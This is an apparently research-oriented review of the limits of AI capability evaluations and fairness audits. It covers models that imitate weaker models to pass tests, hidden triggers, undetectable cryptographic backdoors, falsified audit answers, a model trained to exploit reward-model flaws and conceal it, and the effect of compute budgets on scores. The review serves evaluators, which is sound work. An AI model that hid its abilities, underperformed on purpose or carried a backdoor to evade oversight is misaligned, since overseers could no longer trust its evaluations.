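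| Model | What it can tell apart | Its reply | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reader | All four solutions | The valid solution with the same answer | Passes |
| Answer reader | 3s from 8s | The valid solution with the same answer | Passes |
| Reasoning reader, which mistakes 8 for 3 | Valid from flawed reasoning | A solution ending in 3, with matching reasoning | Fails on the 8s |
| Misreader, which mistakes 8 for 3 | Nothing | The valid solution ending in 3 | Fails on the 8s |

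The full reader detects flawed reasoning but can answer as if it didn't. Its replies are then identical to the answer reader's, so the evaluator can't tell the two models apart. Mahran calls this emulation from above. In general, a model that makes every distinction the evaluator makes has enough information to pass any test the evaluator can grade, provided each question has an acceptable answer. It also has enough information to imitate any model that makes only those distinctions.

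The misreader can't hide its weakness in the same way, because it has to reply identically to a 3 and an 8, and no reply is right for both. An evaluator that tests both inputs will notice the error, which Mahran calls detection from below. A pass on every input therefore shows that the model distinguishes all the inputs the evaluator does, but not whether it distinguishes any others.

Now suppose we add a second evaluator who can judge the reasoning. A cooperative full reader can prove that it reads the reasoning by returning solutions that match in both respects. A full reader that hides this ability can keep returning valid solutions every time, and so fail on the flawed ones exactly as the answer reader does. When a model fails this more demanding test, the evaluators still can't tell whether it is hiding the ability or lacks it.

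If two models give the same reply to every input, an evaluator who sees only their replies can't tell them apart. If one model imitates a weaker one imperfectly, the evaluator can tell them apart only by finding an input where the two replies look different to that evaluator. Even then, the difference shows only that the tested model isn't an exact copy of the weaker one, and it might be an honest model with unusual weaknesses.

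A test for concealment can therefore flag the wrong models. If evaluators treat every failure on the original echo test as a sign of hiding, they will flag the misreader and the reasoning reader, which are both performing as well as they can. They will also clear the full reader, which is hiding something. Mahran recommends including models that really are weak in any trial of a concealment detector, to measure how often it wrongly flags them.

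### Does the imitation result apply to real models?

Because Mahran's theory excludes models with memory between questions, his theorems don't show what an agent that keeps notes can imitate or what its evaluators can detect. But if such an agent matched a weaker one exactly, evaluators still couldn't tell the two apart by their behavior.

Models that pick their words partly at random could pass by luck, so the testing needs a small adjustment. Mahran calculates that a model unable to distinguish two inputs has at most a one-in-four chance of passing on both. If the evaluators test each input five times, its chance of passing every time falls below one in a thousand.

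A more serious limitation is that the theory ignores how hard imitation is. Mahran proves that suitable replies exist, but the model still has to work them out. To pass as a weaker model at hacking, it would need to know which challenges the weaker model solves and what mistakes it makes on the others. Mahran cites experiments in which researchers trained models to approximate a weaker model's pattern of scores, which is easier than matching each of its replies. An evaluator who reads the full transcripts therefore has more chances to catch an imitator than one who sees only pass or fail.

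The theory is also about telling inputs apart, which is necessary for doing a task well but not sufficient. A program that copies its input can tell all inputs apart and passes every echo test, yet it can't do anything useful. Mahran acknowledges that a language model that can copy its prompt also counts as telling all its inputs apart. Detection from below therefore hardly ever applies to such a model. When the model fails to write a working attack, the failure can't be explained by an inability to tell the questions apart, so the theory doesn't prove that the model lacks the ability to write one.

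A model that always answered exactly like a weaker model, in use as well as in tests, would do no more damage than the weaker model. But the imitation might end when the inputs change or when someone fine-tunes the model. This connects Mahran's result with Srivastava's. Evaluators can't detect a perfect imitation on the inputs they test, and a rare trigger could make the model behave differently on inputs they haven't tested.

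### How the same scores can support different conclusions

Two hypothetical, unrealistic models show how much evaluators assume when they interpret test scores. Suppose a test has 200 questions about biological weapons.

Suppose a model correctly answers all 200 questions on a test of dangerous knowledge. Evaluators would normally conclude that the model is dangerous, but this assumes that it didn't just store the answers. A look-up table containing only those 200 questions and their answers would get the same score and be useless for any other question.

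If a model fails all 200 questions on a test, evaluators would normally conclude that it lacks the knowledge being tested. But the model might contain a component that recognizes the test questions and answers them using a much weaker model, while all other questions are answered with the model's full ability. Its scores would match a weak model's, so evaluators who disagree about whether such a component is plausible can reach opposite conclusions from the same results.

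New questions would help with the look-up table, because it has no answers to them. They would help with the second model only if its recognizer missed them, so they won't help if it can recognize tests in general, for example by their style.

Models usually perform about as well on new test questions as on old ones, but this shows only that performance carried over from one set of questions to another. Concluding that it will also carry over to real use requires an assumption. That assumption may be very reasonable for ordinary models, but it needs support from something other than test scores, such as knowledge of how the developer trained the model.

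Sometimes a simple fact about a model, combined with its test results, is enough to rule out one explanation of how it gets its answers. A post on the forum LessWrong, *ruling out lookup tables*, compares an AI that computes a function with one that looks up the answers, and finds that performance alone can't tell them apart. Their size could. There are a trillion ways to pair two numbers below a million. A 100-gigabyte model has less than one bit of storage for each pair, so it can't contain a plain list of all the sums. If it adds randomly chosen pairs correctly, it must be doing more than looking up answers.

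Size is much less useful as evidence when a model has failed a test. A capable model is large enough to hold both a weaker set of answers and a rule about when to use them. To show that this is unlikely, evaluators need evidence about how the developer built and trained the model.

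## Does knowing what kind of model it is make an audit more reliable?

Facts about a model's design help an auditor because they rule out possibilities that the test answers leave open. Researchers who study fairness audits typically imagine a regulator checking whether a lender's model approves one group of applicants more often than another. They describe the regulator's beliefs about the model's design mathematically to work out how many questions those beliefs save. The beliefs can save many questions if the model has to follow a simple rule, but they save none if it could fit any set of answers.

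### Counting the models that remain

The hypothesis class is the set of models that the auditor believes the tested model could be. Each answer from the tested model eliminates the models in the class that would have answered differently, and the remaining models form the version space. The diameter is the largest difference in the audited property between any two models in the version space. If the diameter is zero, the auditor knows the property exactly, even if several models remain.

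For example, suppose a model takes a whole number from 1 to 7 and answers yes or no, and the auditor wants to know what share of the inputs get a yes. If the model must be a threshold rule, it answers no below some cut-off and yes from there upward. There are eight such rules, including the one that always answers no. The auditor first asks about 4. If the answer is no, the cut-off is above 4, so the auditor asks about 6, and then about 5 or 7, depending on the answer. Each answer halves the version space, so three questions always leave one model and a diameter of zero.

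If the model may be any yes-or-no function of the seven inputs, there are 128 possibilities. Three answers settle only three inputs. The answer to each of the other four could still be yes or no, which leaves 16 possible models. The share of yes answers can differ between these models by as much as four-sevenths, so the diameter is about 0.57.

### Fewer questions for simple models

*Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) applies these ideas to demographic parity, which compares a model's approval rates for two groups. If a lender approves 60% of men and 50% of women, the gap is 10 percentage points. The paper assumes a regulator who knows the hypothesis class and the make-up of the population, and who can query the model on any applicant.

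A company could also show the regulator one model and switch to another after the audit. The regulator can repeat the old questions, so the new model must answer those the same way, but it can change any other answer as long as it stays in the class. An audit is manipulation-proof if the regulator's estimate stays within a chosen margin of the truth, whichever remaining model the company switches to. This requires a diameter of at most twice the margin.

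Random sampling can estimate the current model's gap well and still fail this test. Suppose one group has 1,000 possible applicants and the model could approve any combination of them. The regulator checks 500, and the model rejects them all. The company could still switch to a model that approves the other 500, which would raise the group's approval rate from zero to 50%.

If the class is simple, the regulator can ask much more informative questions. A linear classifier multiplies each of an applicant's features, such as income, by a fixed weight, adds up the results and accepts the applicant if the total passes a cut-off. When the regulator varies one feature and holds the others at zero, the decision changes at most once. The regulator can find any such point by repeatedly halving the range, as with the threshold rule.

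Yan and Zhang study this case for groups whose features follow known bell-shaped distributions. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the number of questions needed to estimate the gap grows with the number of features or 1/ε², whichever is smaller, where ε is the permitted error. With ten features and a permitted error of one percentage point, their search takes a few hundred questions, while random sampling takes on the order of 10,000.

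Yan and Zhang describe a strategy for choosing questions that has the best worst-case guarantee of any that doesn't use chance, but they show that even approximating the number of questions it needs is computationally intractable. They therefore designed a more practical method and tested it on logistic regression models, a type of linear classifier, with data on school students and criminal defendants. At every budget from 20 to 120 questions, this method left a smaller diameter than random sampling did.

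The regulator may not have to work out the whole model. In *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, Ajarra and Basu (2026) answer a question that Yan and Zhang left open. They show that the number of questions the regulator must ask the model depends on how freely comparisons between groups can vary within the class of models, which is a narrower matter than how hard the model is to reconstruct.

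### Models that can fit any answers

These savings shrink as the class gets richer. Yan and Zhang prove that for any rich enough class, there is a model and a population for which no strategy does much better than random sampling.

Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, go further for the class of all yes-or-no functions. They prove that, whatever the answers were, the diameter after an audit is:

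2 − (share of group A questioned + share of group B questioned)

The gap can run from −1, when the model approves everyone in one group and nobody in the other, to +1, when it does the reverse. A diameter of 2 therefore means the auditor knows nothing about the gap. Asking the model about 10% of each group only reduces the diameter to 1.8. Only the number of people asked about in each group matters, so choosing them carefully works no better than drawing the same numbers at random. An auditor who knows nothing about the model's design has to allow for every function, so the same result applies.

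Random samples still give good estimates of a model that stays the same. The diameter is so large here because it covers every model that agrees with the answers, including any the company might switch to later.

Most classes are less flexible than this. Godinot and colleagues illustrate the range with a "dictionary" model, which stores a limited number of yes answers and says no to everything else. Suppose there are two groups of 500 possible applicants, and the auditor asks about 50 people in each group and always hears no. Their formula gives these diameters:

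| Yes answers the dictionary can store | Diameter after 100 refusals |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.4 |
| 450 or more | 1.8 |

With room for 450 yes answers, the dictionary is as hard to audit as a model that could be any function at all.

Godinot and colleagues then looked for the same pattern in ordinary machine-learning models. They tried about 500 configurations of linear models, perceptrons (very simple neural networks), decision trees and boosted trees on three datasets, which ranged in size from 395 to about 22,000 people. They measured each configuration's capacity by how well it could fit random labels, and its manipulability by the average diameter after a random audit of 10% of the data. Manipulability rose with capacity, and on two of the datasets it reached almost 2.

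A company that wanted to evade audits could usually choose a highly manipulable configuration and lose less than one percentage point of accuracy. But the configurations that performed best on new data were mostly easy to audit. The results were less clear on the smallest dataset. High capacity is therefore a greater problem when a company is trying to evade the audit than when it simply picks its most accurate model.

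Larger audits reduce the room for manipulation only gradually. In *Fairness Auditing*, Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026) calculate how large a gap in approval rates between two groups a company with an unrestricted model can always create. Suppose each group has 500 people and the model approves half of each. With no audit, the company could later create a gap of 100 percentage points. If the auditor checks 100 people and chooses them as well as possible, the company can still create a gap of 80 points.

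### What the company must not know

So far, the company has answered truthfully during the audit and changed its model afterward. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) considers a company that falsifies its answers during the audit while its customers get the original model. The auditor has a prior, here a set of models that an honest company might plausibly use. If the answers don't fit any model in the set, the auditor concludes that the company is lying.

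Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that a company can always escape detection if it knows the auditor's prior, which is a set of plausible models. They assume the set includes the company's real model, so that the auditor never accuses an honest company, and at least one fair model, because otherwise the auditor would know the verdict before asking anything. The company can then pick a fair model from the set and give that model's answers, which makes it look honest and fair. A prior therefore offers no protection against this kind of lying if it is only a hypothesis class that the company declared.

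The auditor therefore needs some knowledge that the company lacks. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues propose that the auditor keep a private set of cases with correct answers. A company that changes its answers to look fair will usually make more mistakes on these cases, and the auditor can flag the company when its error rate is higher than a good model's should be.

To test this, the researchers trained models to predict employment from Minnesota census data and to recognize attributes such as a smile in photographs of celebrities. They then falsified the models' answers with four standard methods for making models fairer, which could hide differences of 10 to 20 percentage points between groups. When they increased the auditor's budget from 100 cases to 5,000, the amount that the company could hide without detection fell to zero for smile recognition but stayed above zero in the other three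 combinations of model and task. Smiles are easy to recognize, so good models make few errors and falsified answers stand out. On harder tasks, even unaltered models make enough mistakes that a company can hide some falsified answers among them.

Auditors can also hide which questions count. In an ordinary audit of 400 people split evenly between two groups, a company has to change only two answers to hide one percentage point of unfairness. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that makes the company commit to answers for a much larger set of cases. Cryptography then lets the auditor read some of those answers without the company knowing which ones. To be confident of passing, the company has to falsify answers throughout the larger set, which makes it more likely to falsify one that the auditor has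 already checked independently, for instance through the company's public service. By the paper's calculations, the method often roughly doubled the chance of catching the company, but the chance stayed very small on a dataset where one group made up only 8% of the cases.

### Does any of this apply to dangerous capabilities?

All these results concern fairness, mostly in models that answer yes or no. Applying them to dangerous capabilities is an analogy that needs its own argument.

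The definitions carry over easily to capability tests. Evaluators can ask which models are consistent with a series of failures, and whether any of those models has the capability. But a fairness gap is a difference between averages, while a model has a capability if even one way of asking for it works.

Knowing the model's class can therefore matter even more when testing for a capability. In the example with the numbers 1 to 7, suppose that any yes is dangerous and the auditor wants to know whether the model ever gives one. If the auditor knows the model is a threshold rule, a single no at 7 proves that it never says yes. If the model could be any function, the auditor has to ask about all seven numbers to prove this.

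The dictionary that can store ten yes answers shows that an audit can measure the average very well but reveal almost nothing about the best case. After 100 refusals, the diameter is only 0.04, so the auditor knows the fairness gap almost exactly. Yet the model might still answer yes for any ten of the 900 people the auditor didn't ask about.

Evaluators can still learn something from testing a large language model, even though its size and general type rule out very little. The theorem about flexible classes covers every function a model could compute, but ordinary training makes some of these functions far more likely than others. The finding that the most accurate configurations were mostly easy to audit suggests that these differences in likelihood matter in practice, but the evidence is weak because it comes from small models. To use these differences, evaluators would have to judge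 how probable each design is given the model's training, not just whether it is possible.

The result about public priors closely parallels a case in which evaluators expect a harmless model to solve easy hacking challenges and fail hard ones. A developer that knows this could submit a version of its model that produces exactly that pattern of scores.

Keeping the answers private helps less in a capability test than in a fairness audit. Wrong answers on the private cases are suspicious in a fairness audit because the company's real model should be accurate. But an incapable model would give wrong answers on a capability test anyway, so a secret answer key can't expose a model that fails on purpose. Evaluators would need private evidence of what this particular model can do, such as a record of it solving a similar problem for an ordinary user.

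A false belief about the model's class can also be worse than no belief. Suppose a company declares that its model of the numbers 1 to 7 is a threshold rule, but the model outputs yes only for 3. The auditor tests 7, gets no and wrongly concludes that the model never outputs yes. Testing 3 would expose the false declaration, because no threshold rule outputs yes for 3 and no for 7. But the outputs for the other six numbers all fit a threshold rule, so the auditor could test all six without detecting the false declaration.

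Yan and Zhang point to methods that check whether a model belongs to a class, and for some simple classes these take fewer questions than learning the model would. But they only distinguish models in the class from models that differ substantially from every model in it. A model that doesn't fit the class on a handful of inputs could pass, and those inputs might be the ones on which it is dangerous.

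What auditors need also depends on what they are looking for. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied the size of these networks, the number of questions they could ask and how much of the tested model's internal activity they could see. The number of questions and the size of the auditing network mattered most for estimating fairness gaps in small classifiers. Access to internal activity was decisive for detecting that a developer had passed off the model's answer to one input as its answer to another.

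Goyal and colleagues also tested lie detection on four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Access to one internal layer was crucial, but access to more layers added little. More access didn't always help the auditing network detect kinds of lies it hadn't trained on.

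## Do the weights and training data settle the question?

Evaluators with white-box access can read a model's weights and watch its internal activity as it runs. Apart from randomness in word choice, the weights determine the model's response to every input, so an evaluator who fully understood them wouldn't need tests. Such understanding is realistic for a small program. In Wu and colleagues' example, testers are unlikely to hit the small block of dangerous inputs, but anyone who reads the program can see the two numbers that mark where the block starts and ends.

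Nobody can tell what a large language model is capable of just by reading its weights. There are billions of them, all unlabeled, and evaluators need tools to interpret them. These tools can miss things, and answering some questions about the weights may take more computation than anyone has.

### What a probe can measure

A probe is a small program that examines a model's internal activity and reports whether the model is in a particular state. Srivastava considers evaluators who have a probe for the hidden trigger in his unsafe models. His theorem states that they can estimate the model's average harm in real use from this many samples:

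m ≥ (18/(γ²ε_R²)) × ln(12/η)

- m is the number of samples the evaluators need from real use. They need the same number again from tests.
- ε_R is the permitted error in the estimate, with harm on a scale from 0 to 1.
- η is the permitted chance that the error is larger than that.
- γ is the quality of the probe. It equals the share of trigger inputs that the probe flags, plus the share of other inputs that it correctly leaves alone, minus 1.

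A perfect probe has γ = 1, and one that guesses at random has γ = 0. If the probe is right 90% of the time on both kinds of input, γ is 0.8. With ε_R and η both at 0.05, the formula then gives about 62,000 samples. If the probe is right only 60% of the time, γ is 0.2 and the number rises to about 990,000.

The proof contains a mistake, so these figures aren't reliable. Suppose the trigger is present in 10% of inputs, both in testing and in use, and the model does harm on exactly those inputs, so the true average harm is 0.10. With the better probe and unlimited samples, Srivastava's method gives about 0.012, an error larger than the permitted 0.05. The method corrects for the probe's errors without properly accounting for how common the trigger is.

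Evaluators who can score the harm in samples from real use don't need the probe, because a plain average over about 740 samples gives the same guarantee. The probe is useful when they have real inputs but can't tell whether the responses did harm, and the part of the proof that covers this case is sound. Estimating how often the trigger is present, to within five percentage points at 95% confidence, takes about 1,150 real inputs with the better probe and about 18,000 with the weaker one.

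Even this estimate assumes that evaluators know the probe's error rates. Suppose the probe flags 12% of real inputs. If it catches 90% of triggers and wrongly flags 10% of other inputs, about 2.5% of real inputs contain the trigger. If it wrongly flags only 5%, the share is about 8%. If it wrongly flags 12%, real inputs may contain no triggers. To measure how many triggers the probe catches, evaluators need inputs known to contain the trigger, which they don't have while they are still trying to find out whether one exists. They also seldom have samples from real use before a model's release.

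### Backdoors that no practical inspection can find

Some hidden behavior may be impossible to find in practice, even with the complete weights. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor that lets anyone with a secret key change the model's decision by altering an application very slightly.

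Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one noticeably better than guessing. An efficient algorithm runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. An inspector with unlimited time could still find the backdoor.

*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) extends the result to networks that the developer obfuscates before release. Obfuscation makes a program's code very hard to understand without changing what the program does. A company might do this to protect trade secrets or training data.

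| Theorem | Models it covers | What the inspector sees | What the proof assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, black-box | Any classifier | Answers to chosen inputs | One-way functions exist |
| Goldwasser and colleagues, cosine networks | Networks with one hidden layer of random cosine features | Architecture, weights and training data | Certain problems on general lattices are hard, even for quantum computers |
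| Goldwasser and colleagues, ReLU networks | Networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU units, a common type of artificial neuron | Architecture, weights and training data | Sparse PCA, the search for a faint pattern in a few of many variables, is hard |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Any trained neural network that the developer then obfuscates | Architecture and weights | One-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist |

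A one-way function is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. A lattice is a regular grid of points, usually in hundreds of dimensions, and the hard problems involve finding short steps between its points. If two programs have the same size and compute the same function, indistinguishability obfuscation would make them impossible to tell apart efficiently. Kalavasis and colleagues also give a version for language models, which needs a further assumption about hiding messages in ordinary text.

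In the black-box case, an evaluator who gets the weights might notice something odd in the model. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that even then, nobody without the key can efficiently find an input that triggers the backdoor. That evaluator couldn't demonstrate the hidden behavior but would have good reason not to rule it out.

The two results for networks with one hidden layer are more troubling for audits of training. The model can contain a backdoor even when the training data is clean, the company runs exactly the algorithm it promised, and it shows the auditor the random numbers it used. To rule out the backdoor, the auditor must ensure that those numbers were random, for example by supplying them. Goldwasser and colleagues add that this solution suits a company that only provides computing power. It is much harder to apply when the company also designs the training.

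### Do the discoveries of 2026 undermine the theorems?

All these theorems assume, without proof, that certain problems are hard. AI systems solved or weakened several famous hard problems in late 2026, but so far none of those results refutes an assumption in the table.

3-SAT is the problem of choosing true or false for each of n variables to satisfy a list of conditions. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that the time needed to solve it must grow exponentially with n. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted this with an algorithm whose running time is 2 to a power that grows more slowly than n. The algorithm is faster than exponential but does not run in polynomial time. A running time of 2 to the power √n would also refute the hypothesis, yet it eventually outgrows every polynomial. A polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT, by contrast, would rule out one-way functions.

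OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in the same month. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses. No computer could store a puzzle that large, so the discovery doesn't help an inspector in practice.

In November, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for problems on certain structured lattices, which have extra algebraic regularity. It runs in quasi-polynomial time, slower than polynomial but far faster than exponential. Aaronson (2026) concludes in *Now It Can Be Told* that these problems no longer count as hard for quantum computers, although the algorithm is too slow to use in practice.

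The theorem about cosine networks concerns lattices in general, not this special family. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a statement by a group of cryptographers, notes that Anthropic found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. Some of Anthropic's other results strengthen the theory behind these lattices. Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, agrees that systems built on unstructured lattices are no weaker. She has a stake in the question because she helped prove the backdoor theorems and co-founded an encryption company.

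In December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't name the affected systems, but said the weaknesses are unrelated to the lattice results and don't affect the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards institute, which use different mathematics.

This does not affect the black-box theorem, which needs only a single one-way function to exist, because the post-quantum standards still provide candidates. Srivastava's black-box theorem needs trapdoor one-way functions. The weaknesses may have eliminated some older candidates, but lattices provide others. Neither announcement concerns sparse PCA.

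The theorem of Kalavasis and colleagues assumes that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible, and this assumption is the hardest to check. The best-known candidate method relies partly on the mathematics of elliptic curves, as does much of the internet's older cryptography. If the undisclosed weaknesses extend to the curves it uses, that method could fail. The theorem would still hold if another method worked, but there would be less reason to believe that one did.

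### Planted backdoors and ordinary training

The theorems show that a dishonest developer can build certain models with backdoors that nobody can find. They provide almost no evidence about how often honest developers produce models with hidden abilities, because each proof relies on someone choosing a secret key and planting behavior that responds to it. Nobody does this in ordinary training, which strengthens whatever improves the model's results on the training examples and so doesn't strengthen a mechanism that never operates during training.

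Ordinary training can still leave an ability hard to bring out, for instance when a developer trains a model to refuse. But rewording the request or writing a better prompt often gets around the refusal. The theorems give no reason to think that training alone would make an ability as hard to unlock as one protected by a cryptographic key.

The white-box theorems also cover unusual models. In the networks with random features, the hidden layer keeps its initial random weights, while developers of language models train every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues call their result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor would survive further training. For obfuscated networks, evaluators can simply ask for the weights from before the obfuscation and give no negative verdict if the developer refuses.

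The theorems about small networks also concern backdoors that only change a decision from yes to no. A model needs far more internal machinery to write a working cyberattack, and the theorems don't show that a developer could hide all of that machinery from an inspector.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that evaluators think there is a 10% chance that ordinary training has obscured a dangerous ability in a model, and a 0.1% chance that the developer has hidden one behind an undetectable backdoor. The second estimate depends on how much they trust the developer. An inspection catches 90% of the ordinary cases and none of the planted ones. If it finds nothing, the chance of an ordinary hidden ability falls to about 1.1%, while the chance of a planted one stays at about 0.1%. The inspection is well worth doing, even though it does not reduce the risk of sabotage.

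Evaluators who fear sabotage can also try to disable a backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyze a method that adds random noise to the input and averages the model's outputs. This blocks backdoors that rely on very small changes to the input, but a developer who knows how much noise to expect can design one that needs a larger change. Further training may not help either, because a developer can rewrite any network so that standard training leaves it unchanged, although an auditor would probably notice this.

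### Does access help in practice?

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested the value of access directly in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They built a model organism, a model deliberately trained to have a hidden trait. They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 supposed flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. One flaw was giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit many of these flaws and to avoid admitting this. Its hidden objective was to get high scores from reward models, regardless of what the user wanted.

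Four teams had three days to find the model's objective. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three succeeded. Their methods included searching the data, provoking the model with unusual prompts, and using sparse autoencoders, which split a model's internal activity into parts that people can try to interpret. The fourth team could only send inputs and read outputs, and it failed.

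This result is consistent with access helping, but four teams is a very small sample. Even if access made no difference and one team was bound to fail, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the team without access. The successful teams also had both the weights and the data, so we can't tell from this comparison how much each contributed.

The training data may have been unusually helpful here because it contained documents describing the flaws the model was exploiting. A model could also learn a dangerous ability from documents that don't look suspicious individually. For example, it could learn to find software flaws from millions of ordinary programs and discussions of bugs. A search of the data may turn up a trigger phrase, but if a search for "bioweapon" finds nothing, the model may still have learned the relevant biology from textbooks.

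The teams were also looking for an objective, which is a propensity rather than a capability. The model acted on it in ordinary conversations, so the teams could notice the behavior and then try to explain it. Investigators have less evidence to work from when a model has an ability it isn't using.

In Goyal and colleagues' lie-detection experiments, access to a single internal layer provided most of the benefit of access to the model's internals. Limited access can therefore be enough for some purposes, but this may not extend to detecting unused abilities, because lying is something a model does during the test.

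### When a probe finds nothing

Interpretability tools are better at showing that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. If researchers find the part of a model that carries out a dangerous task, and switching it off stops the model from doing the task, they have strong evidence of the ability. If they find no such part, the model may lack the ability, or the tools may have missed it.

Mahran explains one way that tools miss things by treating a probe as another observer that can tell some internal states apart but not others. Suppose a probe reports the sum of two internal values. It gives 4 whether the values are 3 and 1 or 1 and 3. If only the second pattern goes with the dangerous ability, a reading of 4 can't show that the ability is absent. Unlike a failed test, the probe can mislead in this way without any deception by the model.

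This problem arises in practice because neural networks store more features than they have dimensions, in overlapping patterns. More probes help only if the new ones separate states that the old ones merge. Ten probes that all measure the sum of two values are no better than one, but adding a single probe that measures the difference would determine both values.

What a probe can detect also depends on the model's input. A model's skill at attacking computer systems may not show up in its internal activity while it translates a recipe. Evaluators therefore have to run the probe on tasks that require that skill, so they again face the problem of choosing the right tasks.

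The strength of a probe's negative result as evidence depends on the probe's error rates. Suppose researchers try a probe on models that they have trained to hide an ability, as in experiments on sandbagging. It flags 80% of these models and 10% of models that lack the ability. If evaluators think a new model is 20% likely to have the ability and the probe does not flag it, the probability falls to about 5%. This result is useful evidence, and for a model that fails its tests on purpose, it may be much better evidence than another failed test.

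But suppose the new model hides its ability differently from the training examples, and the probe flags only 10% of such models. That is no more often than it flags harmless models, so a negative result would leave the probability at 20%. Goyal and colleagues' auditing networks had similar difficulty with unfamiliar kinds of lies. A probe's record on one kind of hidden ability is therefore weak support for a negative result on another, unless researchers have also tried it on models that hide their abilities in very different ways.

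## How far does a score depend on how the model is run?

A model's score depends on both its weights and how the evaluator runs them. The evaluator decides how long the model may work, which software surrounds it and which of its answers count. Two evaluators can therefore give the same model the same tasks and report very different scores.

### What a larger budget adds

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured how much the computing budget affects scores. They ran six Anthropic and OpenAI models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five benchmarks. They also reanalyzed AISI's earlier results on two cyber benchmarks, bringing the total to 12 models and seven benchmarks.

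The token limit for each run ranged from 5 million to 100 million, depending on the benchmark. Because a model can only take in a limited amount of text at once, the researchers used context compaction, in which software replaced earlier turns with a summary written by the model whenever the text passed 130,000 tokens. The model could submit up to 999 answers to the same task, but a run ended early if it gave essentially the same answer three times in a row. On the five main benchmarks, the model was told whether each answer was right in half of the runs, and only that its answer had been saved in the other half.

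The table compares scores at the study's budget with scores at the largest budget other evaluators typically use. The gains are averages across the six models.

| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget (tokens) | Study's budget (tokens) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
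| TerminalBench | Tasks on a command line | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software engineering | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medical advice | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains varied a lot between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. The gains on the software benchmarks are small partly because the usual budgets are already large. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a follow-up to the study, reports that going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the same two benchmarks by about 25%.

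In tests of hacking, models score much higher when they can use more tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that models solved about 8% of its tasks only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the limit added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In AISI's illustration, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million. That is about 5 points per doubling, so if the pattern continued, the model would succeed about 35% of the time with 100 million. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found the same pattern in simulated attacks on whole networks, with no sign of a plateau.

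### Why a fixed budget understates newer models more

When McFadyen and colleagues looked at what newer models do with the extra tokens, they found that these models solved more tasks than older ones on all six benchmarks in this part of the analysis, counting only tasks that a model solved in at least two runs. Newer models also solved those tasks more consistently on five of the benchmarks, but used fewer tokens per solution on only four. They therefore gained mainly by solving harder tasks, and some of those solutions appear only at large token budgets.

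The length of the tasks helps explain this. AISI compared the number of tokens models needed for cyber and software tasks with the time a skilled person would need. A model needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour-long task, and billions for a week's work. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. An expert would need about 20 hours to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network, and no model that AISI tested completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

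AISI measures a model's cyber ability by its time horizon, which is how long a human would need to do the tasks that the model completes 80% of the time. For the best models in its analysis, the horizon was about 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Among models released over the previous year, the upward trend in time horizon was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget. A forecast based on the smaller budget would therefore underestimate both what models can do now and how quickly they will improve.

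These are averages. Newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark, so a failure by the latest model doesn't always mean older models would fail too.

### How to read a curve that flattens

Evaluators can plot a model's success rate against the tokens it has used. If the curve is still rising when the token budget runs out, the final score is only a lower bound. McFadyen and colleagues count a curve as still rising if its final slope is at least one percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. By this measure, all six models tested on TerminalBench were still improving at 10 million tokens, as were all ten tested on AISI's capture-the-flag challenges at 50 million and three of the five tested on The Last Ones at 100 million.

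The other two models' curves on The Last Ones had flattened, probably for opposite reasons. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had stalled at a low score, while Claude Mythos Preview had already completed most of the steps. When a curve flattens near the top, the test may not have enough hard tasks. AISI found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest tasks in its narrow cyber suite with only 2.5 million tokens, so those tasks couldn't measure the models' limits.

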